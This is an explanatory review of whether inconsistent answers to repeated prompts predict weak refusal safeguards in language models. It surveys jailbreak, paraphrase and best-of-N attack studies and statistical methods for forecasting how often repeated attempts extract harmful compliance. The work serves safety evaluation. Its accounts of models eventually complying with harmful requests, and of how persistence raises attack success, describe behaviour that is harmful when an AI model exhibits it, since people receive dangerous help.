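# Does variation in a model's repeated answers predict fragile alignment?

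## Why unstable answers might reveal weak safeguards

Developers train large language models to decline some requests, such as a request for a working keylogger (software that secretly records what someone types), but the training does not guarantee the same decision every time. Someone who sends one harmful request twenty times may get nineteen refusals and one answer that helps. Some safety researchers think inconsistent answers to a prompt could be a sign that the safeguard is weak there and will fail when someone rewords the request, attacks the model or trains it further.

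Repeated answers are easy to collect. Whether differences among them predict failure depends on why the answers differ and on the kind of failure.

### How one prompt comes to have many answers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature, the probability of that token is

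P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position.

Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring token. Suppose only two opening tokens matter, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and the refusing token scores higher by 2. The helpful token then has a probability of about 2% at a temperature of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 27% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, and engineers call this greedy decoding. A real refusal depends on more than a single token, but a different early token changes the input to every later step, so two answers can end up very different.

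Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports asking a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The paper traces the differences to server load, which changes how many requests the server processes in a batch. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how the results are rounded. When that order was fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. Rounding errors this small can change a greedy choice only where two tokens score almost equally.

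Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so chance can affect the reasoning as well as the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) accounts for this by sampling five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers after each trace.

### From texts to a failure probability

A prompt x therefore has a distribution of answers. Before these can be analysed statistically, a judge (a model or a person) must label each one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled answers to 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had a judge model label every answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. The failure probability p(x) is the chance that one sampled answer to x shows the unwanted behaviour, such as compliance with a harmful request. It depends on the model and the temperature.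 For a yes/no behaviour, the variance between answers is p(1−p), which is largest when p is one half and zero when the model always refuses or always complies.

Judges matter more here than in most evaluations, because they disagree most about answers that fall between refusal and compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated harmless requests that models had refused once. Most first refusals held up, but for one model, GPT-5.6 sol, the share that did not ranged from 1.1% to 29.1%, depending on how the scoring treated answers that two judges disagreed about.

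Older evaluations gave some reason to ignore the effects of sampling. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, repeated its benchmark three times on 26 models and found that the overall rate of compliance barely changed. This is compatible with Larsen's finding that 18–28% of prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once, because flips in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out in an average.

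### What it means for a safeguard to be weak

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. For instance, developers might reward "I can't help with that" when a prompt asks for a ransomware note, and penalise an answer that supplies the note. Larsen points out that the usual methods optimise for human preferences and may not explicitly encourage the model to make the same decision each time it answers the same prompt. Such training can make compliance unlikely without ruling it out.

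A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of known jailbreaks on eight models with downloadable weights. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain harmful prompts to 18.65% with jailbreaks.

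A perturbation is milder. It changes a prompt's wording or form but not its meaning. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" might become "What is the way to terminate a Python process?" *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures how often models accept one paraphrase of a harmless request and reject another.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers trained or tested a model on and those it receives later. A model that learned to refuse mostly from English chat messages faces a distribution shift when users start writing to it in Swahili. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses "robustness" for stable performance under perturbations, attacks and distribution shifts. This common usage makes it easy to treat evidence about one as evidence about the others.

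Alignment is fragile when a model behaves as intended on ordinary inputs but stops doing so after a small or foreseeable change in input, sampling or training. For example, a model might refuse a request in its default voice but help when told to play a certain character. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) examines this case in two Llama 2 models, where an attack's success depended on the persona the model had adopted. Ten paraphrases of the same persona produced similar readings on an internal measure of refusal, so the persona mattered more than its exact wording. A tester who only reworded prompts would probably have missed the weakness.

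### The proposal and its appeal

The proposal is to sample dozens of answers to each prompt, have a judge label them, and treat disagreement among the labels as a sign that the model is near a boundary between refusing and complying. A prompt passes if every answer is a refusal and gets flagged if the answers are mixed.

The two-token example shows why varied answers might reveal a weak safeguard. At temperature 1, a score gap of 2 in favour of refusing gives 12% compliance, and twenty answers would include at least one failure about nine times in ten. A gap of 8 gives compliance about once in 3,000 answers, so twenty answers would almost certainly all be refusals. Now suppose a rewording lowers the refusing score by 2. Compliance rises to 50% where the gap was 2 but stays below 0.3% where it was 8, so disagreement among the original answers would have identified the weaker safeguard. But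 a jailbreak that lowers the score by 10 defeats both safeguards, and twenty ordinary answers don't show how large a shift an attacker can produce.

*Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that, in 1,000 jailbreak attempts on four models, token entropy (uncertainty about the next token) was consistently lower in safe refusals than in harmful answers. This comparison of finished answers does not establish that refusals with higher entropy will later fail, and refusals may have low entropy partly because they are short and formulaic. Larsen found that, within each of four models, prompts with more compliance also had less stable answers. This is partly arithmetic, because when most prompts get almost nothing but refusals, any rise in compliance also raises the variation.

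The method's practical advantages are easier to establish. It needs only the model's outputs, so an outside tester can apply it to a commercial model without seeing the weights or token probabilities. It doesn't need labels of correct answers, because the tester only counts disagreements, though the judge still has to tell a refusal from compliance. It also doesn't need attack prompts, which take work to build and become less effective over time. Maple and colleagues withhold theirs from the public partly because developers could train against them and raise their models' scores without making the models more robust in general.

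Forum posts about AI reliability make a broader version of this suggestion by analogy with engineering. Power grid operators monitor stability directly instead of waiting for a blackout, so perhaps evaluators could watch for inconsistency in a model before its errors become visible. This is a hypothesis, and the analogy is not evidence that a model's refusals become inconsistent before they fail.

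Researchers usually grade such a warning by its AUROC, which is the chance that a random prompt whose safeguard later failed had a higher warning score than a random prompt whose safeguard held. If safeguards fail on ten prompts and hold on ten others, there are 100 such pairs, and a score that ranks 80 of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A signal can detect failures with a high AUROC without predicting them. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), an entropy-based alarm distinguished failed answers from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.9999 on the Apertus model, but its early-warning rate was about 4%. The failures in that work appear to be answers stuck in repetition, so the figures should not be carried over to refusals, though the difference between recognising a failure and predicting one still applies.

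### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that variation predicts fragile alignment may mean any of the following:

1. Variation predicts rare failures on the same prompts.
2. Variation predicts failures on altered prompts, whether someone has reworded them innocently or turned them into jailbreaks.
3. Variation predicts failures after further training, or on a new distribution of inputs.

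Predicting rare failures on unchanged prompts mostly requires sampling more answers to those prompts and counting the failures. If the failure probability p is 1% and stays there, 1,000 people who send the prompt should get about ten failures between them, but a tester who samples it twenty times has an 82% chance of seeing none. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, models each answer as an independent trial with a fixed failure probability and estimates that probability by repeated sampling. Independence is an approximation, since shared server conditions can make answers resemble one another. Broadwater found that models with similar scores on a shallow test of three answers per prompt could have quite different failure rates under heavier sampling. The shallow test ran at temperature 0 and the deeper one also at 0.5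 and 0.8, so the number of answers may not fully explain the different results. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) finds that stronger alignment makes harmful answers so rare that estimates from a few samples become unstable.

Models sometimes comply with a reworded version of a prompt they have refused. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) treats refusal as a local boundary in the space of possible prompts. Heverin took about 65 prompts that each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, had refused, and tried 25 variations of each one. The models refused more than 94% of the variations, but at least one variation got at least partial compliance for 27.7% of the original prompts with GPT-4o and 31.8% with GPT-4.1. What the prompt asked for mattered more than the style of rewording. The models gave way most often on requests for ransomware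 notes and never on requests for malware code.

This experiment varied the wording and took one answer per variation, so its support for the idea of a boundary is less direct than it looks. A prompt that had a 1.5% chance of failing regardless of wording would still fail at least once in 25 answers about 31% of the time. Some of the variations also changed the request itself, for example by asking for a more abstract description, so they did more than perturb the prompt. Testing whether variation predicts failure on altered prompts would require measuring variation on the original wording first, then altering the prompts and checking whether those with more variable answers failed more often.

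The link may not be automatic. Maple and colleagues treat safety on plain prompts and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties, because models with similar scores on plain prompts can differ considerably in how easily attackers can jailbreak them. Three of the five larger models in their test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. This may reflect real robustness, but it may also reflect errors by the automated judges or models refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak.

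Further training raises a different problem, because repeated sampling draws every answer from one fixed set of weights and fine-tuning changes those weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models trained in the same way can have different weak points. Sampling one of these models more often would improve the estimate of its own failure probabilities, but a tester needs answers from several training runs to measure how much those probabilities vary between runs. To test a new distribution of inputs, the tester needs kinds of prompts that the original sampling left out.

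## Measuring how much the answer to one prompt varies

Tests of these three claims all start with the same measurement. A tester collects N labelled answers to each prompt at fixed settings, summarizes the labels as one number, and ranks the prompts from least to most variable. Researchers calculate this number in several ways, and the choice affects which prompts look worrying.

### Four ways to summarise twenty labels

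Larsen gives label counts for a few unstable prompts. One of them, a request for a copyrighted passage, got 10 refusals, 7 answers that gave partial help and 3 that complied.

If only full compliance counts as failure, the estimated failure probability p is 3/20 = 0.15, and the behavioural variance p(1−p) is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. If partial help also counts, the same 20 answers give an estimated p of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which is nearly twice as high and the maximum possible.

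The entropy of the labels avoids that decision, because it keeps all three categories. If p_c is the share of answers with label c, then

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

For the copyright prompt H is 1.44 bits. It would be 0 if every label matched and 1.58 if the three labels were equally common. (Semantic entropy applies a similar formula to groups of answers with the same meaning.)

Larsen's own measure, the Safety Stability Index, is the share of answers that have the most common label. Here it is 10/20 = 0.5. With three labels it can range from one third to 1, and Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

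The flip rate is the share of prompts in a set whose label changes at least once. A single prompt either flips or doesn't, and this one does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses the same name for a different measure, defined for each item as 1 minus the share of the most common verdict, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

A second, invented prompt with 19 refusals and one compliant answer shows how the measures differ:

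| Measure | 10 refusals, 7 partial, 3 compliant | 19 refusals, 1 compliant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p(1−p), counting only compliance as failure | 0.1275 | 0.0475 |
| Entropy of the labels | 1.44 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Safety Stability Index | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Flips? | Yes | Yes |

The flip rate doesn't distinguish between these two prompts, and it depends heavily on N. With two possible labels, the chance that N answers include both is 1 − p^N − (1−p)^N. For a prompt with p = 1%, that is about 5% with five answers, 18% with twenty and 63% with a hundred. The same model's flip rate therefore rises as the tester collects more answers, so flip rates from different studies are only comparable at the same N. The other three measures each settle towards a fixed value as N grows.

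### How often small models change their decision

Larsen's study, in its October 2026 revision, is the most direct measurement of this kind for refusals. It used 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, without adding any jailbreak. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered every prompt under all 20 combinations of temperature (from 0 to 1) and random seed. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from a different developer, judged all 70,080 answers.

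| Model | Flip rate, all 20 settings | Flip rate at temperature 0 (5 answers) | Flip rate at temperature 1 (5 answers) | Mean stability index | Share of answers that refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

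Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average flip rate from 7.8% to 19.4%. Llama's flip rate more than quadrupled, while Qwen 3's hardly changed above a temperature of 0.3. The average stability index fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, because at every temperature most prompts got the same label every time.

More than half of the flipping prompts only ever moved between refusal and partial help, which is less alarming than a move to full compliance. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 settings dropped from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting partial help as compliance instead lowered it to 17.8%.

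The unstable prompts also cluster by subject. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 that asked for copyrighted material. Their average stability index was 0.568, 89% of them were unstable, and the models fully complied with them 46% of the time. The 15 prompts about self-harm averaged 0.990, and none was unstable. Larsen suggests that training gives the models clear guidance about self-harm but not about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful at all.

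If that is right, much of the measured instability reflects a vague rule. A tester who ranked these prompts by instability would put copyright requests at the top, but a vague rule about copyright is a different problem from a weak safeguard against weapons requests. Surface features of the wording, such as average word length and the number of obviously sensitive terms, predicted with an AUROC of 0.73 which prompts would be unstable.

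Larsen also examines how reliable a single answer is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one label drawn from the twenty matched the most common label 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Drawing three labels from the full twenty raised agreement to 95.1%, and drawing ten raised it to 97.8%.

I would put less weight on these figures than the paper does, for two reasons.

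The stability index equals the chance that one label picked at random from the twenty matches the most common label, so the 92.5% only restates the average index (here with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge). The most common label is also a poor standard for safety, because a majority vote would record the copyright prompt above as a refusal even though the model complied 3 times in 20.

Larsen lists several limitations. The models are small, no person checked the labels, each temperature was run with only five seeds, and the 0.8 threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The prompts are plain requests, and jailbreaks may show different patterns. The study therefore measures how much refusals vary, but not whether an attack would have made the models comply with the prompts whose answers varied.

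### Stability and refusal can come apart

Within each model, the rank correlation between compliance and the stability index was between −0.47 and −0.70. Larsen interprets this as evidence that models answer borderline requests inconsistently, but the definitions alone could produce an even stronger correlation. If a judge uses only two labels and every prompt has a failure probability p below one half, refusal is always the most common label and the index equals 1−p, so the correlation is −1 for any model. The observed correlations are weaker because some answers give partial help, models comply with some prompts more than half the time, and many prompts have tied scores.

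A more informative test would check whether the index and p together predict a separately measured outcome, such as compliance after the prompt is reworded, better than p alone.

The comparison between models shows the opposite pattern. Gemma 3 12B had the most stable decisions but the lowest share of refusals, 78.5%, with partial help in another 14.4% of its answers. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time but had the highest flip rate. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a model can have a better stability score and refuse less often. This is possible because the index gives the maximum score to a prompt that the model complies with every time.

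### What repeated tests add to a benchmark score

Broadwater's shallow and deep tests used the same 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. In the shallow test, at temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the deep test, with 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time.

How far apart the models are depends on what counts as failure:

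| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that never clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were answers that hedged or changed the subject without explicitly refusing, and most of GPT-OSS's were incoherent. Only the failures in the top row are close to what people usually mean by a failed safeguard.

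Something besides the number of answers per prompt probably differed between the two tests, although Broadwater attributes the contrast in their results to that number. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for one that fails to refuse clearly, and nothing for the rest. Scoring the 100-answer results this way gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below their scores on the three-answer test. An average over three answers per prompt has the same expected value as an average over a hundred, and chance is unlikely to produce gaps this large across 270 answers.

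Collecting more answers per prompt also helps by showing which prompts fail occasionally. For all four models in the study, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the test with more answers per prompt. Some decrease is inevitable, for the same reason that flip rates rise with N.

Temperature had less effect here than in Larsen's study. As temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, failure rates stayed roughly level for three of the models and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS. Temperature can evidently affect variation between answers differently from the average failure rate.

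### Sampling, server arithmetic and the judge

A label can change because the software sampled different tokens, because the server rounded its sums differently, or because the judge labeled the same text differently. Only the first two change the model's answer, so a tester studying the safeguard has to separate them from the judge's errors.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, so the variation that remains gives an idea of the effect of rounding. In Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical texts at temperature 0 for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Most of these differences in text don't change the decision, since Qwen 2.5's label flipped on only 9.2% of prompts at that temperature. Rounding may affect reasoning models more, because a small early difference can change the rest of the chain of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical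 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports this effect when the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version changes.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether rounding can change a refusal. Three small models answered the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes, and an automated scorer flagged changed decisions. A human reviewer read 63 of the flagged cases and found that only 17 were real changes. The others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal. After correction, the decision changed in about 0.16% of comparisons.

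Kadadekar then ran 55 of the flagged cases again. On standard server software, 22 of them changed label, but none did on software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. This is good evidence that rounding caused those flips. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, an early version of this software took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers that normally took 26.

In the same work, across 15 models, those whose text changed more often with batch size also had safety labels that changed more often, with a correlation of 0.91. This seems to favour the proposal, but some link is unavoidable because a consistent scorer gives identical text the same label. The result also compares whole models under one mild disturbance, so it doesn't show that variation on a particular prompt predicts failure on that prompt.

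#### Judges that change their minds

When a model's answers to a prompt are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. Larsen found mixed labels for 1 of the 643 Llama prompts with five identical greedy answers, and for 9 of the 154 such Qwen 2.5 prompts. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were therefore judge errors. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other 722 prompts, it would account for about 50 of the 81 flips, although nobody has measured that. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

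There is a way to estimate this noise without waiting for identical answers. Suppose the judge would call an answer y a failure with probability h(y) if it labelled y many times. The variance of the labels for one prompt then splits into two parts:

p(1−p) = Var[h(y)] + E[h(y)(1−h(y))]

Here p is the share of labels that are failures. The Var term comes from differences between the answers, and the E term comes from the judge's inconsistency. If the judge labels every answer twice, independently, the two labels disagree with probability 2E[h(y)(1−h(y))], so half the disagreement rate estimates the E term. For example, if p = 0.15, the total variance is 0.1275. If the two labels disagree on 4% of answers, the judge's inconsistency contributes 0.02, or about a sixth of the total.

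How much of the variation comes from the judge depends on the task. Yagubyan asked two OpenAI models 50 times which of two answers was better, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. That is probably a high estimate for safety work, because the tasks were general and the answers were deliberately close in quality. The order of the answers also varied, so some reversals reflect a preference for whichever came first. But safety judges' verdicts can also be unstable. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that raising a safety judge's temperature from 0 to 1 could lower measured attack success by 15 to 54 percentage points.

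#### Judges that disagree with each other

A tester needs a second judge or a person to catch a mistake that the first judge makes every time, because rerunning the first judge only repeats it. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B also label the answers from two of the models, and it agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of them. Both judges labelled most answers as refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

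The judges agreed much less about compliance, the label that matters most here, than about refusals. Llama labelled 1,955 answers as compliance and Claude labelled 2,915, but both gave that label to only 1,417. That is 41% of the answers that at least one judge labelled as compliance, compared with 91% for refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate also varied from 27% to 32% depending on the judge.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found a more extreme case of the same problem. They had six LLM judges rate the same answers in six languages. On requests for advice in fields such as finance, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because it gave nearly everything the same label. The judges also disagreed about what was safe.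 Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe because, by its reasoning, a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly did not.

The effect of such differences grows when a test counts a prompt as failed after a single bad answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. They then counted the requests with at least one successful answer:

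| How the answers were judged | Requests with at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| No listed refusal phrase appears | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with a scoring guide | 50% |
| Informal reading by one author | About 42% |

With one answer per request, all three automated checks had found no successes. So repetition exposed failures that a single answer missed, but the size of the effect depends on the judge. The phrase check did worst because it counted incoherent text without a refusal as a success. The manual figure is the most believable of the four, though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as subjective.

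Counting a prompt as a failure if the model complies in any of many answers magnifies the judge's errors, even when they are rare. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as compliance, at random, a prompt that the model always refuses will appear to fail at least once in 20 answers 18% of the time, and at least once in 100 answers 63% of the time. Real errors cluster on ambiguous answers, so the effect will usually be smaller. Still, with 20 answers per prompt, a flip rate of 18% could in principle come from a model that never changed its decision. An occasional error has much less effect on measures based on averages, such as p(1−p) or the stability index.

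### How much twenty answers can show

Even with a perfect judge, a small sample leaves a wide range of possible failure probabilities. If a prompt has failure probability p and its answers are independent, the chance that all N answers are clean is (1−p)^N. At p = 13.9%, 20 answers would all be clean 5% of the time, so a tester who sees 20 clean answers can say with 95% confidence only that the prompt fails less than about 14% of the time. With 100 clean answers, the bound falls to about 3%.

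The failure rate is also hard to estimate for prompts with some failures. If 3 answers out of 20 comply, the 95% interval for p runs from about 3% to 38%. This excludes a failure rate above 50%, but not one of 5%.

A prompt that fails only rarely, with p = 0.001, gives 20 clean answers 98% of the time, and then it looks perfectly stable on every measure in this section. Broadwater found that estimates of the failure rate settled after roughly 20 to 50 answers per prompt. That may be enough for an average over many prompts, but it is far too few to reliably detect failures this rare on a single prompt.

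The effective sample can also be smaller than the number of answers. Where Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical greedy answers, those five carry no more information than one, so Larsen's 20 answers amount to 16. Each temperature also has its own failure probability, so pooling answers across temperatures gives a figure for a mix of settings that no user encounters. To forecast a deployed model's behavior, a tester should sample at the temperature its users will get.

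These limits also affect the ranking of prompts. In Larsen's data, between 72% and 82% of prompts, depending on the model, never changed label in 20 answers. These prompts all have a stability score of exactly 1, so the index can't be used to tell which is closest to failing. More sampling would break some of the ties, but a tester needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a prompt with p = 0.001. Doing this for all 876 prompts would take 2.6 million answers per model.

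## Predicting rare failures on the same prompts

Counting rare failures directly takes thousands of answers per prompt, so researchers have developed ways to forecast them from smaller samples. Repeated sampling suits this task well because the failure probability p that a tester estimates also applies to later answers, provided the model, settings and prompt stay the same.

### From one answer to many

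Since N independent answers are all safe with probability (1−p)^N, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p)^N

For a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers, this chance is about 1% with 100 answers, 10% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this matters for plain harmful requests. They took 313 requests without any jailbreak and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1:

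| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy answer | Requests with at least one, 10,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single automated judge labelled these answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even very rare errors could inflate the counts. The Olmo result implies a random error rate of at most about one in 50,000 on that model's answers, but the judge could make more mistakes on the other models' answers.

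Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes too much compute for routine use. Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they use importance sampling. They sample from a modified copy of the model that produces harmful text more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. If the copy writes a certain harmful answer 500 times as often as the original, that answer counts as 1/500 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

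*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers still rarer outputs, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps. If each of six steps has a one in ten chance given the step before, the probabilities multiply to one in a million, but each step is common enough to estimate from a modest sample. The paper also proposes a score for these estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The score stays finite when an estimate is zero, which plain sampling usually gives for events this rare.

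### Why the average failure probability misleads

The formula above needs the p of each prompt, not the average over many prompts that benchmarks usually report. Suppose a model always complies with one of ten requests and never with the other nine. The average p is 10%, and the model complies with only that one request, however many times someone tries each. If all ten requests had p = 10%, a hundred tries at each would almost certainly get compliance on every one.

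Real sets of prompts fall between these extremes. When p differs between prompts and N is above 1, a forecast based on the average p is always too high, because the curve 1−(1−p)^N flattens as p rises and so its average over the prompts is lower than its value at the average p. To forecast the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, a tester therefore needs to know how p is spread across the requests.

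### Fitting the spread

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate this spread by assuming it follows a Beta distribution. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks and call their method SABER.

SABER needs only the number of successes, k_i, in n attempts at each of K harmful requests. In each attempt, an attack method writes a version of the request, the model answers, and a judge labels the answer. Here p_i is the chance that an attempt at request i succeeds, averaged over the versions the attack method might write. The mathematics is the same if a tester keeps the wording fixed and resamples only the answer.

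A Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1)

The mean is α/(α+β). When α is below 1, requests pile up near p = 0, and the pile gets heavier as α falls. If p_i comes from this distribution, the chance of seeing k_i successes in n attempts is

P(k_i) = C(n, k_i) · B(k_i+α, n−k_i+β) / B(α, β)

where C counts the ways to choose k_i of the n attempts and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Feng and colleagues multiply these chances over all K requests and choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.

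The benefit is clearest for requests with no successes. A simpler method estimates each p_i as k_i/n, so if a request had no successes in 100 attempts, it predicts none in any number of attempts. Under the Beta fit, which also draws on results from the other requests, many of these requests have a small but nonzero p that 100 attempts were too few to reveal.

Averaging (1−p)^N over the fitted distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbroken after N attempts:

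1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by about 10^(−α).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, which gives a mean p of 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, α = 0.4 and β = 4 | ASR@N if every request had p = 9.1% |
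| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | nearly 100% |

If each of 100 attempts uses a new, randomly chosen request, the chance that at least one succeeds depends only on the mean p, and here it is over 99.9%. A company can therefore use the mean to estimate whether its model will ever comply with someone, but it needs the spread of p to estimate how many of the requests a persistent attacker could eventually get answered.

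#### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The version of SABER that worked best in most tests takes only α from the fit and starts from the success rate that the tester has already measured:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

In the example, 26.4% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 0.1^0.4, which is about 0.4, leaves 10.5% unbroken after 1,000, so the forecast is that 89.5% will be broken. The exact formula gives 89.4%. Basing the forecast on a measured rate removes the dependence on β and partly corrects for a spread that isn't quite a Beta distribution.

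Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then forecast ASR@1000 from random samples of 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that treats k_i/n as the true probability. The largest error was about 6 points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. With 50 attempts per request, the average error rose to 2.3 points.

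These are good results, though the test was fairly easy. The true ASR@1000 was above 87% in 10 of the 12 combinations, which leaves little room to overestimate, and the forecasts extend the data only tenfold. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't check any probability below one in 10,000, and they point out that AI companies need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the 10,000 in the study's data.

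The assumption that p follows a Beta distribution also sometimes fails. It passed statistical tests in 9 of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests with estimated p near 0 or 1.

### How rankings reverse

The spread of p also explains why one attack can look more dangerous than another in a small test but less dangerous in a large one. In Feng and colleagues' tests with GPT-4.1-mini and the HarmBench judge, ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write attacks, had a higher success rate on a single attempt than a method that makes random changes to the text. By 15 attempts, the random method had the higher success rate.

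| Attack method | α | β | Mean p from the fit | Measured ASR@1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75% |
| Random text changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 93% |

According to the fit, ADV-LLM works almost every time on some requests and almost never on many others, so extra attempts add little. The random changes rarely work on the first attempt, but they have a modest chance against most requests, and a modest chance adds up. (In one passage Feng and colleagues write that a small α means risk grows quickly with N. Their own formula implies the opposite.)

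The ranking of models can also change with the number of samples. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B when they drew few samples, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each. A claim that one model is safer than another therefore needs to specify the number of attempts.

### Does the growth follow a power law?

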